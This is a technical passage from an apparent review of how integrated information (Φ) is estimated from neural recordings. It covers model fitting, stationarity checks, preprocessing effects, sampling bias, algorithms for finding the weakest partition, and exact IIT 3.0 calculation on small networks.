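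A model whose order is too high fits noise. When Φ is based on p past steps, each unnecessary step makes both the whole and its parts look more predictable than they are, but the effect is larger for the whole because its model has more weights. With eight channels cut into two halves and n samples, each unnecessary step adds about 16/n nats to Φ. With 1,000 samples, ten unnecessary steps add about 0.16 nats, which is more than the exact Φ of most of the eight-unit networks that Barrett and Seth studied. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several orders. If Φ keeps rising as the order increases, overfitting is a likely cause.

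### State-space models

A *state-space model* avoids the need for a long list of past values. It assumes a hidden state z that summarises everything in the past relevant to the future, and it has two equations:

z(t+1) = F z(t) + K e(t)

x(t) = C z(t) + e(t)

Here e is the error in predicting x from its whole past, and F, K and C are matrices of weights. These models can describe the same processes as VARMA models. An autoregressive model of a single node in the two-node system would need infinitely many weights, but a model of this kind needs only one number for its hidden state.

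The main advantage of state-space models for estimating Φ is that any subset of the channels also follows a state-space model. *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* (2019) adds that filtering, downsampling and adding measurement noise also preserve the state-space form, but generally not a finite-order VAR model. One can therefore fit a single model to all channels, delete the rows of the observation matrix C for channels outside a part, and solve the discrete algebraic Riccati equation for that part's prediction error. This gives the information in each part's whole past without requiring a separate model order for each part. The covariances at any single lag can also be computed from the model.

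Barnett and Seth compared VAR and state-space models for estimating Granger causality, which measures how much one channel's past improves the linear prediction of another. They simulated a two-channel system 10,000 times, with 1,000 samples each time, and filtered the signals to add a moving-average part of increasing length. As this part grew, the VAR estimates became more biased and less able to detect the true connection, while the state-space estimates deteriorated more slowly. Barnett and Seth recommend state-space models as the default.

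There is a strong theoretical case for using state-space models to estimate Φ, since Φ also depends on how well parts predict themselves, but this test did not include Φ. The analyst still has to choose the size of the hidden state. With n channels and a hidden state of m numbers, the model has 2mn free parameters, compared with pn² for a VAR model of order p. For eight channels, a hidden state of 20 numbers needs 320 parameters and a VAR model of order 10 needs 640. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) also notes that the sampling distribution of state-space estimates of Granger causality is unclear, so significance tests require simulation or resampling.

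### Checking stationarity and fit

A recording is stationary enough for the covariance formulas if its means are constant and its covariances depend only on the lag, not on when in the recording they are measured. Otherwise, the formulas can give a nonzero Φ for unconnected channels. Suppose two such channels contain only independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both baselines jump halfway through the recording. A jump of 1.4 gives a Φ of 0.026 nats and a jump of 4 gives −0.241 nats, although the correct value in each half is zero.

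The usual checks run in the following order.

1. Look for a *unit root* in each channel. A channel with a unit root behaves like a random walk, in which every disturbance shifts the level permanently. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test assumes a unit root and looks for evidence against it. The KPSS test assumes that there is none and looks for evidence of one.
2. Fit the model and confirm that its spectral radius is below 1. For an order above 1, the relevant matrix is the one for the stacked vector of present and past states.
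3. Test whether the residuals are *white*, meaning uncorrelated from one time to another. If they are not, the model has missed some temporal structure.
4. Simulate data from the model and compare its correlations with those in the recording. This is the *consistency test*, and the result is the percentage of the correlation structure that the model reproduces.

The ADF and KPSS tests can disagree because they start from opposite assumptions. In the worked example in the toolbox manual *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* (Seth, 2011), ADF flagged one strongly autocorrelated channel and KPSS flagged none. AIC gave a model order of 3 and BIC gave 2, and the example uses 3. The residuals passed their check, and the consistency was 90%. Seth suggests a threshold of 80% as a rule of thumb but notes that the consistency test has no critical value.

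The ADF and KPSS tests check each channel separately for a wandering level, so both can pass a recording in which the coupling between channels changes halfway through. Since Φ depends on that coupling, the analyst should also compare S, L and Φ between the first and second halves. The spectral radius shows only whether the fitted model is stable, and Yule–Walker, a common fitting method, always produces a stable model, even from nonstationary data.

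Whiteness tests differ in how many lags they check. Seth's toolbox uses the Durbin–Watson test, which compares each residual only with the one before it. A model of order 1, wrongly fitted to the delayed two-node system, passes this test because its residuals have no correlation at one step, even though each node has a correlation of 0.59 with its own value two steps earlier. A portmanteau test, which checks many lags together, would detect the misfit.

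Kiefer, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Whole-Brain Causality Networks During Guided Visual Searching*, ran the full set of checks on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Their signals were generally not stationary, so they replaced each value with its change since the previous sample. The differenced signals passed both the ADF and KPSS tests. They used HQ to select a model order of 42, or about 41 milliseconds of history. The model was stable and its residuals passed a portmanteau test, but it reproduced only about 76% of the correlation structure. They used it anyway, whereas *Conflict processing networks*, another MEG study, kept only models that reproduced more than 80%.

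Both studies measured directed influence, not Φ. For Φ at one lag, comparing the model's S and L matrices with the recording's at that lag is a more relevant check than overall consistency, because the formula uses only these matrices.

### What preprocessing does to Φ

Preprocessing changes the temporal structure that Φ measures. The table below shows the effect of common operations on the two-node system with weights of 0.4 and independent noise. The lag is always one sample of the processed signal, and values are exact and given in nats.

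| Operation | Whole | Each node | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.511 | 0.212 | 0.086 |
| Differencing | 0.149 | 0.068 | 0.012 |
| Averaging each sample with the one before | 0.974 | 0.593 | −0.211 |
| Keeping every second sample | 0.263 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| Averaging separate pairs of samples | 0.365 | 0.223 | −0.081 |
| Adding measurement noise (variance 1) | 0.212 | 0.080 | 0.052 |

*Detrending* subtracts the best-fitting straight line from each channel. Seth recommends doing this routinely, along with subtracting the mean. It is the mildest remedy for non-stationarity. It removes slow electrode drift, which would otherwise look like a dependence on past values shared by many channels, but it does not remove a sudden jump or a change in coupling. If brain activity itself drifts, for example as a patient becomes sedated, detrending also removes part of the signal of interest.

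*Differencing* can make a random walk stationary, but it is more drastic because Φ then describes how past changes in the signals predict later ones. In the two-node system, which was already stationary, differencing reduces Φ by 86% even though the connections stay the same. Kiefer and colleagues had a good reason to difference their data, but Φ values from differenced and undifferenced signals are not comparable.

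*Filtering* can reverse the sign of Φ. Averaging each sample with the previous one, one of the mildest low-pass filters, takes Φ from 0.086 to −0.211. Successive values now share a sample, so each node's past predicts its present far better, and the sum subtracted for the parts grows by more than the term for the whole. Barnett and Seth note that Granger causality does not change when suitable filters are applied to each channel separately. Whole-minus-sum Φ lacks this invariance. This is a serious concern for studies that compute Φ within a frequency band, because a narrow filter creates much longer-lasting correlations than a two-sample average. Filtered signals also need a higher model order, as Seth advises for band-pass filters. Kiefer and colleagues avoided band-pass filtering in their causality analysis for a related reason, and used only notch filters to remove interference at specific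 frequencies.

The effect of downsampling depends on the method. Keeping every second sample is the same as doubling the lag, except that it discards half the data. A model of order 1 remains of order 1, but its coefficient matrix becomes A² instead of A. Elvira points out that this can change the pattern of connections. For example, in a chain from node 1 to node 2 to node 3, node 1 appears to drive node 3 directly. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) shows that downsampling can also create spurious Granger causality.

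Standard software applies a low-pass filter before discarding samples so that fast rhythms do not appear as slow ones. The result therefore reflects filtering as well as downsampling. In the table, averaging pairs of samples gives −0.081, while skipping samples gives 0.013. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* also reports opposite trends for two such methods in fly recordings analysed with the theory's own algorithm. For Gaussian processes, *Multiscale Information Decomposition* (2017) shows how to calculate information measures exactly after filtering and downsampling, using a state-space model derived from the original VAR weights. An analyst could use the same approach to calculate how much of a difference in Φ between two laboratories comes from their sampling rates.

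Measurement noise has an effect similar to that of preprocessing choices, weakening the dependence between samples and so lowering Φ. In Elvira's simulated chain of five nodes, noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the connection weights in a fitted VAR model from 0.6 to between 0.31 and 0.38.

Because the brain does not stay in one state, researchers usually analyse short windows of data. *Non-rapid eye movement sleep and isoflurane-induced anesthesia show divergent subcortical connectivity patterns*, a study of mice, used four-second windows, standardised each channel within the window, and tested for stationarity with the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test. Standardising does not change whole-minus-sum Φ, because this measure does not depend on the channels' units. A shorter window makes a change of brain state within it less likely, but leaves fewer samples for estimating the same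 number of covariances or weights.

*EEG-Based Quantification of Cortical Current Density and Dynamic Causal Connectivity* used windows long enough to give the model at least ten data points per parameter. If each channel's value at each sample counts as one data point, eight channels with an order of 7 need at least 560 samples, or 2.2 seconds at 250 samples a second. Hu and colleagues used one-second epochs of 1,000 samples from 12 electrodes in a rat's brain. An order of 10 requires 1,440 parameters, so a single epoch provides 12,000 data points when 14,400 are needed. They addressed this by using a penalty to set the less important parameters to zero and then re-estimating the others by ordinary least squares.

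Short windows also cut off slow activity. Deep sleep and many anaesthetics produce waves of around one cycle per second, so a one-second window contains about one wave, and subtracting the window's mean removes anything much slower. More is lost in the unconscious state, where slow waves are strongest, and this alone could produce a difference in Φ between sleep and waking. A long lag also leaves fewer pairs of states to estimate from. A one-second window at 250 samples a second has only 200 pairs that are 0.2 seconds apart.

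Window length must also be the same in every condition, because estimates from few samples tend to be too high. The true value is zero for eight unconnected channels of pure noise split into two groups of four, but the average estimate at a lag of one sample is about 0.064 nats in a one-second window and 0.016 nats in a four-second window.

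## Sample size and the search for the weakest division

Estimates of Φ from short recordings tend to be too high because of chance correlations. In any finite recording, the past of one channel correlates slightly with the present of another, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The Gaussian formula depends on the square of each correlation, so positive and negative chance correlations add up instead of cancelling.

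### How large the error is

Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) quantify this effect in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*. When k variables are independent of l others, and the mutual information between the two sets is estimated from N independent samples, 2N times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution with kl degrees of freedom for large N. That distribution has mean kl, so the average estimate is kl/(2N) nats instead of zero. For Gaussian data the bias is about the same when the variables are dependent, because the average error in log det S depends only on the numbers of variables and samples.

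For a whole system of n channels, k and l both equal n, so the bias is n²/2N. The two halves, with n/2 channels each, have a combined bias of n²/4N. Subtracting the halves from the whole therefore leaves Φ too high by n²/4N. With 3,000 samples, that is 0.005 nats for 8 channels and 0.34 nats for 64. Reducing the 64-channel bias to 0.01 nats would take about 100,000 samples, or nearly seven minutes of recording at 250 samples a second.

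Repeating the recording does not reveal this bias. With 64 unconnected channels and 3,000 samples, the estimates of Φ have a standard deviation of only about 0.01 nats, so ten recordings would all give values near 0.34 nats, even though the true value is zero.

The bias also depends on the partition. Separating k channels from the other n − k gives a bias of k(n − k)/N. With 64 channels and 3,000 samples, the bias is 0.02 nats for cutting off a single channel and 0.67 nats for the atomic partition. Sampling error alone can therefore make a lopsided cut look weaker than an even one.

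### Serial dependence and minimisation

These formulas assume independent samples, but successive EEG samples are strongly dependent. Cliff and colleagues correct for this with an *effective sample size*. If two unconnected channels each keep 0.9 of their previous value, 3,000 samples measure the correlation between them only as precisely as about 315 independent samples. On fMRI data, Cliff and colleagues found that standard chi-square tests, which ignore this dependence, gave false positives more than 80% of the time for mutual information and 65% for Granger causality, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. Filtering out each signal's autocorrelation beforehand did not solve the problem. Their own tests, which use the effective sample size, kept the rate at 5%.

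One might expect serial dependence to make the bias in Φ larger too, but for whole-minus-sum Φ it can reverse the sign. If unconnected channels each keep a fraction a of their previous value, the bias at a lag of one sample is approximately

k(n − k)/N × (1 − 2a²)/(1 − a²).

For eight channels split into two groups of four and 3,000 samples, the bias is 0.005 nats when a is 0, 0.004 when a is 0.5 and −0.017 when a is 0.9. Slow signals often drift together by chance, which makes them look partly redundant, and the formula subtracts this apparent redundancy twice. In the same example, stochastic interaction and Φ_G have biases of 0.008 and 0.005 nats, whatever the value of a.

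The search for the weakest partition also lowers the estimate, because the lowest of several noisy values tends to be too low. If four partitions have the same true φ and independent errors, the lowest of the four estimates is on average about one standard deviation below the true value. Barrett and Seth's two-way ring has four equivalent cuts into connected halves. Its exact Φ is 0.128 nats, and sampling bias alone should have raised the estimates to about 0.133, but the estimates from ten recordings of 3,000 points averaged 0.122. Taking the minimum probably accounts for most of the shortfall.

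### Corrections

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, extended this correction to redundancy and synergy by assuming that the information from the separate sources has the same percentage bias as the total. In simulations with ten variables in each of three groups, the corrected estimates centred on the true values even in small samples. Venkatesh and colleagues call the method heuristic because they have no proof that it works in general. It also assumes independent samples. Their printed formula for the bias lacks a factor of one half, so anyone who uses it as printed will subtract twice the expected bias.

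Under the minimum mutual information rule, integrated synergy (ψ) is positive even for disconnected nodes. The decomposition that Venkatesh and colleagues compute gives these nodes zero synergy because it is additive across independent systems.

*Extrapolation* relies on the bias being roughly proportional to 1/N. One calculates Φ for the full recording and for half of it, then subtracts the second value from twice the first. For 64 channels of pure noise, this gives 2 × 0.34 − 0.68 = 0. In their 2019 study, Toker and Sommer extrapolated to infinite data for simulated networks that they had cut in two. The true Φ_G across the cut was zero, and the extrapolated values were significantly closer to zero than the original ones. The method needs no formula for the bias, but the recording must be stationary throughout.

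*Shrinkage* replaces the measured covariance matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, often one that keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero. This weakens chance correlations and makes the matrix invertible when there are more channels than samples. It also weakens real correlations, and it can lower or raise Φ. In the two-node system with weights of 0.4, reducing every correlation by 10% lowers Φ from 0.086 to 0.074 nats. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the same reduction raises Φ from −0.203 to −0.114. Automatic methods usually shrink short recordings more than long ones, so an analyst who compares conditions should fix the amount of shrinkage or at least report it.

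A *surrogate baseline* estimates the bias from the data. Each surrogate shifts every channel in time by a different random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This preserves each channel's memory but destroys its relationship to the others. The Φ values of many surrogates show what unconnected channels with the same memory would give, including the negative bias of slow signals. Each surrogate needs its own search for the weakest partition, because otherwise the baseline leaves out the effect of minimisation. Subtracting the average surrogate value corrects the bias only approximately, since connected channels with memory can have a different bias from unconnected ones.

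### A stability test with a near-tie

Barrett and Seth tested how consistently they could estimate Φ for seven networks of eight nodes. They simulated ten recordings of 3,000 points for each network and another ten of 10,000 points. In six networks, the standard deviation of the estimates was less than 11% of their mean at both lengths.

The seventh network was a two-way ring with a few long-range connections added. Its estimates fell into two clusters, only one of which was near the true value of 0.1266 nats. Six of the ten recordings gave estimates in the correct cluster with 3,000 points, but only four did with 10,000.

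The cause is the normalisation that Barrett and Seth use to choose a partition. Without it, the weakest cut would usually separate a single node from the rest, because that cut breaks few connections. In a fully connected network of eight nodes, isolating one node separates 7 pairs of nodes, while cutting the network in half separates 16. Barrett and Seth therefore divide φ by the smaller of the two parts' entropies, choose the partition with the lowest result, and report the unnormalised φ for that partition.

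In the seventh network, the correct partition has a normalised value of 0.0213, and a less even one has 0.0218. Their unnormalised values are much further apart, at 0.1266 and 0.0966 nats. A tiny sampling error is enough to make the search select the wrong partition, which lowers Φ by almost a quarter.

More data did not help because the gap between the normalised values is only 0.0005. If the estimates vary about as much as those for the plain two-way ring, the error in a normalised value is roughly 0.0013 with 3,000 points and 0.0007 with 10,000. Both errors are larger than the gap, so the choice between the partitions remains close to random. Reducing the error to a third of the gap would take about 200,000 points. Chance could easily produce the drop from six correct recordings to four.

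Near-ties cause problems even when the exact covariances are known. As connections gradually change in strength, the normalised values of two partitions can cross. Where they cross, the unnormalised values still differ in proportion to the entropies, so Φ jumps. Barrett and Seth showed this in one of the networks they had evolved for high Φ, whose best two partitions had normalised values of 0.0421 and 0.0424. When they gradually weakened a single connection, Φ changed abruptly as the uneven partition became the best one.

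Barrett and Seth reject the two obvious ways to avoid these jumps. Selecting the partition by unnormalised φ would bring back the trivial one-node cuts. Reporting the normalised value would remove the jumps, but the result would no longer be an amount of information.

#### What the normaliser does to continuous data

Normalisation by entropy has a worse flaw when the data are voltages, because entropy, unlike φ, depends on the units of measurement. An EEG channel with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts has an entropy of 3.7 nats in microvolts and −3.2 nats in millivolts. Dividing a positive φ by a negative entropy gives a negative quotient, so the search for the lowest quotient favours divisions with high φ over those with low φ. Standardising the channels removes the dependence on units, but the entropy of a part can still be negative if its channels are highly correlated.

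Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, decided against this normalisation because entropies can be negative, and they consider whether and how to normalise an open question. The 2008 version of the theory normalised and the 2014 version did not. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) explains that the current version normalises again, but by the number of possible connections between the parts, which does not depend on units. An analyst could do the same with a time-series measure, though Φ would still jump when the minimum switched from one partition to another.

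### Searching for the weakest partition

A system of n channels has 2^(n−1) − 1 bipartitions, which is 127 for 8 channels, 8,191 for 14, 524,287 for 20 and about 9 × 10^18 for 64. Allowing any number of parts makes the search much larger, with 4,140 partitions for 8 channels and over 4 million for 12. The current theory's search is no easier, because according to Griffith the computation it requires grows in proportion to n!, the product of all whole numbers up to n.

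Most researchers therefore consider only bipartitions. Kitazono and colleagues note that the weakest bipartition is also the weakest partition if φ is unnormalised and splitting a system further always increases it, as it does for the measures they studied. But splitting a group of similar channels into more parts can lower whole-minus-sum φ, so for that measure the weakest partition may have more than two parts.

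#### Even bipartitions and the atomic partition

Some studies consider only cuts into equal halves, which makes normalisation unnecessary. For 12 channels this reduces the number of cuts from 2,047 to 462. For 64 channels it still leaves about 9 × 10^17, too many to search. The restriction can also exclude the weakest division. If a 12-channel system consists of two unconnected groups of four and eight, its Φ is zero, but every cut into equal halves splits at least one of the groups.

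The atomic partition needs no search. Toker and Sommer (2016) compared it with the weakest bipartition and with a partition into *modules*, groups of nodes with more connections inside the group than to the outside. They simulated 15 random networks of 12 nodes, cut each in half in all 462 possible ways, and made 20 recordings of every intact and every cut network. They defined a measure's accuracy as the percentage of cuts for which its values were significantly lower than in the intact network.

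Surprisingly, Φ_AR detected the cuts more accurately with the atomic partition and the modules than with the weakest bipartition. Decoder-based Φ* did about equally well with the atomic partition and the weakest bipartition, but worse with the modules. Calculations with the atomic partition or the modules took less than five seconds each, even for the largest networks tested. Accuracy approached 100% in networks that were highly integrated before the cut.

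This is good evidence that the atomic partition responds to lost connections, but it doesn't show that the partition identifies the weakest link. For example, two separate copies of the two-node system have a Φ of zero across the cut between them, while the atomic partition gives 0.17 nats. In the 15 intact networks, the correlation between values across the atomic partition and values across the weakest bipartition was only 0.10 for Φ_AR, compared with 0.91 for Φ*. The atomic partition may therefore be an acceptable shortcut for Φ*, at least in small networks like these, but it is a poor one for Φ_AR.

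#### Queyranne's algorithm

Queyranne's algorithm finds the weakest bipartition without examining every one, provided that the measure is *submodular*, meaning that adding a channel to a set increases the measure at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. The algorithm orders the channels so that the cut isolating the last channel is the weakest one that separates it from the channel before it. It records that cut, merges the two channels into one and repeats until no more cuts are possible. It then returns the weakest cut it recorded. The number of evaluations grows only as the cube of the number of channels.

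Stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not submodular, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to work for them. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on simulated 14-node systems, where they could check the answer by exhaustive search. For stochastic interaction, it found the weakest bipartition every time. For Φ_G, it succeeded every time in randomly connected systems and 97% of the time in systems made of two unconnected blocks. In the few failures, the value of Φ_G was nearly right, but the algorithm isolated one node instead of separating the two blocks.

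Queyranne's algorithm also found the weakest division for both measures in 100 random selections of 14 channels from electrodes on a macaque's cortex. With all 64 channels, exhaustive search was impossible, so Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm's results for stochastic interaction with those of a slower random search. The two methods gave the same result for all 15 one-minute recordings. Queyranne's algorithm needed about 87,000 evaluations, and the random search needed about 608,000 before it converged.

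Kitazono and colleagues estimate from their timings that the faster search would find the weakest bipartition of 100 channels in 197 seconds for stochastic interaction and about two days for Φ_G. An exhaustive search for stochastic interaction would take an estimated 10^25 seconds. The researchers did not test the faster search on whole-minus-sum Φ or Φ*, so its accuracy for those measures is unknown. They also warn that normalising a submodular measure can make it no longer submodular.

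#### Spectral clustering

In 2019, Toker and Sommer proposed a method of searching for the bipartition with the lowest normalised Φ_G. It uses *spectral clustering*, which treats the channels as a network linked by their correlations and looks for two groups of similar size with weak links between them. Toker and Sommer apply the clustering to 2,189 versions of the correlation matrix, each made with a different rule for weakening or removing small correlations. They then calculate normalised Φ_G for every resulting bipartition and keep the one with the lowest value.

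The following table shows how often each method found the same partition as an exhaustive search. The unnormalised results come from Kitazono and colleagues and the normalised ones from Toker and Sommer.

| Test | Queyranne's algorithm | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised stochastic interaction, 14 simulated nodes | 100% | – |
| Unnormalised Φ_G, 14 simulated nodes | 97–100% | – |
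| Unnormalised Φ_G, 14 macaque channels | 100% | – |
| Normalised Φ_G, 14 or 16 simulated nodes | 3% | 95% |
| Normalised Φ_G, 14 macaque channels | 18% | 50% |

The choice of algorithm therefore depends on whether one normalises. Queyranne's algorithm is the better-tested option for unnormalised values, but it often isolates a single node, which normalisation is meant to prevent.

For larger systems, Toker and Sommer cut simulated networks of 50 to 300 nodes in half, so that they knew the correct partition. On average, the normalised values across the estimated partitions were within 0.001 bits of those across the true cut. The partitions themselves were less accurate. They scored each one by the percentage of node pairs that it kept together or separated just as the true cut did. This score exceeded 80% in 37 of 40 networks with 50 nodes, but in only 10 of 40 with 300 nodes.

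Spectral clustering handled all 125 usable electrodes from each of two macaques and was much faster than the alternatives. Queyranne's algorithm had not finished the normalised search after two weeks, and Toker and Sommer stopped a random search after ten days. By then, the random search had found two partitions in one animal with normalised values 0.0002 bits lower than that of the spectral partition. These two had little in common with the spectral partition or with each other.

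Toker and Sommer reasonably regard such small differences in the normalised value as a sign of success, but the reported Φ_G is that value multiplied by an entropy. If the smaller entropy were 100 bits, a difference of 0.0002 would become 0.02 bits, and near-tied partitions with different entropies could differ by far more in Φ_G. It would be safer to report Φ for several of the weakest partitions, along with the number of channels on each side. When comparing conditions, an analyst can also check whether the difference remains with the same partition in both.

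### Comparing conditions

A comparison between waking and sleep can mislead even if both recordings have the same length. Deep sleep strengthens slow waves, which makes successive samples more alike. For the unconnected channels described earlier, increasing this similarity by raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average estimate of whole-minus-sum Φ by 0.021 nats with 3,000 samples. Integrated information theory predicts a drop in Φ when consciousness is lost, but this drop is entirely an estimation error. Calculating a surrogate baseline separately for each condition would reveal the error.

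Studies with different numbers of electrodes are hard to compare for another reason. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) points out that even the true mutual information tends to grow with the number of variables. For example, two groups of seven channels with correlations of 0.25 share more information than two groups of five with correlations of 0.3.

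A subtler difficulty remains with unlimited data and a fixed number of channels. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, studied two correlated sources, X and Y, that jointly determine a target:

T = 0.5X + 0.5Y + noise.

Each source has a variance of 20, and their covariance is 10. Liardi and colleagues changed only the variance of the noise, g, and used the minimum mutual information rule. Their formulas give these values in nats:

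| Noise variance g | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy minus redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.607 | 0.779 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.299 | 0.159 | −0.140 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.018 | −0.033 |

The system changes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant at a noise variance of about 1.9, although the sources affect the target in the same way throughout. The last column is the information the sources provide together minus the sum of what each provides alone, the same kind of difference as whole-minus-sum Φ. The sign of such a difference can therefore change just because a signal becomes noisier.

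Dividing by the total information does not fix this. Synergy accounts for 56% of the total in the first row and 26% in the last. Liardi and colleagues generated thousands of random Gaussian systems and found that redundancy and unique information dominate when the total is small, while synergy dominates when it is large.

Their remedy, NuMIT, compares each system with random systems that carry the same total information. It generates random connection weights and covariances, adjusts the noise until the total matches, and calculates redundancy and synergy for each random system. The result is a rank, so a synergy of 0.9 means that the real system has more synergy than 90% of the random ones.

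Liardi and colleagues applied NuMIT to MEG recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. For each person, they sampled 1,000 sets of ten brain regions, divided each set into two parts and fitted a VAR model of order 1. Before normalisation, synergy and redundancy were both lower under all three drugs than under placebo. After NuMIT normalisation, redundancy was still lower but synergy was higher. Dividing by the total information instead gave few significant differences and no consistent pattern.

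NuMIT also made the results depend less on the definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues calculated the effect of each drug under two definitions and correlated the results across people. The correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.49 when they divided by total information and from 0.69 to 0.79 when they used NuMIT, although the improvement was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons.

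The two sets of drug results are compatible. Under the drugs, the brain carried less synergistic information in absolute terms, but more than one would expect given how little information it carried in total. If integrated information theory is about the absolute amount, the unnormalised decrease is the relevant finding, and normalisation would hide it.

The ranks also depend on the random systems chosen for comparison. Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a realistic random brain would look like, and that unsuitable comparison systems could obscure a real effect. Their models are linear, and they leave the extension to ΦID, the sixteen-part decomposition, for future work. NuMIT does not remove sampling bias either. If a short recording inflates the total information, the method will match the real system to random systems that carry too much information.

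## Running the theory's own algorithm on small models and binarised recordings

A computer can calculate Φ exactly for a system of a few on-off units. Researchers have used such systems to check how well time-series measures track exact Φ. Some have also reduced brain recordings to a few on-off channels to run the algorithm on them.

### The calculation

Most of this work uses IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, as implemented in the free software package PyPhi. PyPhi takes as input a *transition probability matrix* with one row for each state of the system and one column for each unit. Each entry is the probability that the unit will be on at the next step if the system is in that state now. Three on-off units have eight states, so their matrix has 24 entries.

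The calculation deals with one present state at a time.

1. Choose a group of units, called a *mechanism*, and another group, called its *purview*, which may overlap with it. Calculate what the mechanism's present state implies about the purview's next state.
2. Replace some of the connections between the two groups with random noise and measure how much the probabilities change. The smallest change that any such cut produces is φ for this mechanism and purview.
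3. Repeat for every purview and keep the largest φ. Do the same for the purview's previous state, treating all previous states as equally likely. The mechanism's φ is the smaller of the two results.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every possible mechanism.
5. Divide the system into two groups, replace the connections from one group to the other with noise, and recalculate every mechanism. Φ is the total change in the mechanisms' causes and effects, weighted by φ, for the division that changes them least.
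6. Repeat all this for every subset of the units and keep the subset with the largest Φ.

This φ is defined for a mechanism, whereas the time-series measures define φ for a partition. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) give the example of two channels, A and B, from a fly's brain at a moment when both were off. For A as the mechanism, φ was 0.0632 over A's own next state and 0.0191 over B's, so step 3 kept A's effect on itself.

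The cut in step 5 removes connections in one direction only. A purely feedforward system has no feedback connections, so a cut in the feedback direction changes nothing and Φ is zero. IIT 4.0 uses the same input and exhaustive searches, but it adds up the integrated information of the causes and effects and of their overlaps.

The searches make the calculation very slow. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) says that computing time for n on-off units grows as n × 53^n, so each extra unit multiplies it by about 60. If five units took one second, ten would take 26 years. The paper gives 10 to 12 units as the practical limit without special assumptions about the system.

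### How well other measures track exact Φ

Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units. A unit switched on if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones, so each state always led to the same next state. They calculated Φ for 61,224 states with the IIT 3.0 algorithm. Time-series measures give one value for a whole recording, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with each network's *peak Φ*, the highest value in any of its states.

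Unlike real recordings, the artificial ones were made by setting each network to every possible state in turn and letting it run. An undisturbed network of this kind soon settles into a single state or a repeating loop, so its recording would reveal much less.

The table gives ordinary correlations for the first five rows, which are shortcuts within the algorithm, and rank correlations for the rest.

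| Quantity | Correlation with peak Φ |
|---|---|
| Only considering cuts that isolate one unit | 0.999 |
| Assuming that cuts create no new mechanisms | 0.999 |
| Skipping step 6 and using only units that can take part in feedback | 0.987 |
| Skipping step 6 and using the whole network | 0.977 |
| Estimating from five randomly chosen states | 0.859 |
| Peak of the 2008 measure | 0.838 |
| Number of reachable states | 0.827 |
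| Φ* | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity (how poorly the recording compresses) | 0.722 |
| Variance of the units' next states | 0.718 |
| Entropy of the recorded states | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 |
| Mutual information, from the first version of IIT | 0.306 |

The shortcuts are accurate but save little time, and they still need the full transition matrix. Φ* looks like the best option for recordings, but its correlation of 0.816 overstates its usefulness. Most of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0, like a feedforward network, or exactly 1, which is typical of a simple one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlation fell to 0.698 for Φ*, 0.703 for the number of reachable states and 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. Network size may also have raised the correlations, because they pool networks of different sizes. Average Φ rose from 0.015 with three units to 0.386 with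 six, and larger networks have more states to reach.

Φ* failed most clearly in a cluster of networks where it was high and peak Φ was low. One likely reason is that Φ* cuts connections in both directions at once, so it counts one-way influence, which IIT 3.0 does not. For Φ* and most of the other measures, networks with low values also had low peak Φ, but peak Φ varied widely among networks with high values. Nilsen and colleagues therefore suggest using these measures to identify systems with low Φ or to compare groups of networks, but not to rank individual networks.

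None of the time-series measures can track Φ from one state to the next. Even the 2008 measure, which gives a value for each state, had a correlation of only 0.622 with IIT 3.0 across individual states. The study left out whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ_G, so it provides no evidence on how either relates to IIT 3.0.

#### Counting states

The number of reachable states did as well as Φ*, although it does not measure integration. In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016) explain how this number relates to Φ. If many states lead to the same next state, that next state reveals little about what came before, which limits its Φ. They prove that a system's average Φ has an upper limit that depends on the number of reachable states and on how much the units' next states vary.

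A high upper limit on Φ does not make a high Φ likely. A camera chip made of separate photodiodes can reach all of its states, yet its Φ is zero. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend counting states only when there is already reason to think a system is integrated.

They tested the idea on 56 small networks that they had evolved by computer for high Φ. After adjustment for network size, average Φ correlated at 0.668 with the number of reachable states and at 0.452 with the variance of the units' next states. Its correlation with Lempel–Ziv complexity was 0.406. Nilsen and colleagues attribute the lower correlations in earlier work to a difference in the kind of unit, because their own units all followed a simple threshold rule. Evolving networks for high Φ may also have lowered the correlations, by removing the easy contrast between networks with and without integration. Nilsen and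 colleagues' correlations dropped towards these values when they removed the networks with a peak Φ of 0 or 1.

#### Why one of Barrett and Seth's networks disagreed

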